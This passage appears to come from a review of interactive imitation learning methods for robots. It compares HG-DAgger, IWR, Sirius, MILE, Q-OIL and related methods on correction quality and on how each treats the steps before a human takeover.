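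The results also depend on the quality of the corrections. Teegavarapu and colleagues varied this in simulation by taking corrections from policies with different success rates. When the corrections came from a policy that always succeeded, most methods learned quickly and HG-DAgger was competitive. Q-OIL had its largest lead when the corrections came from policies that succeeded only 42–58% of the time. Luo and colleagues similarly found that RLIF's advantage over HG-DAgger was much greater with poor experts. An imitation method that performs very well in a test with expert corrections can therefore perform poorly with ordinary operators.

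The case for using the robot's own steps is better supported. IWR, Sirius, MILE and Q-OIL all use them, in different ways. IWR, MILE and Q-OIL each did better than HG-DAgger in at least one test where a person decided when to take over. Sirius beat IWR, which had beaten HG-DAgger, so the evidence for it is indirect. The main exceptions are the tie on MILE's lander task and EIL's small car, which took longer than HG-DAgger's to learn to avoid collisions.

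There is less agreement on what to do with the steps just before a takeover. IWR copied them and still beat HG-DAgger, Sirius did better by ignoring them, and penalizing them helped in the GAINS simulations, where the robot was also rewarded for success. No study has compared all three treatments using the same learner and the same human takeovers.
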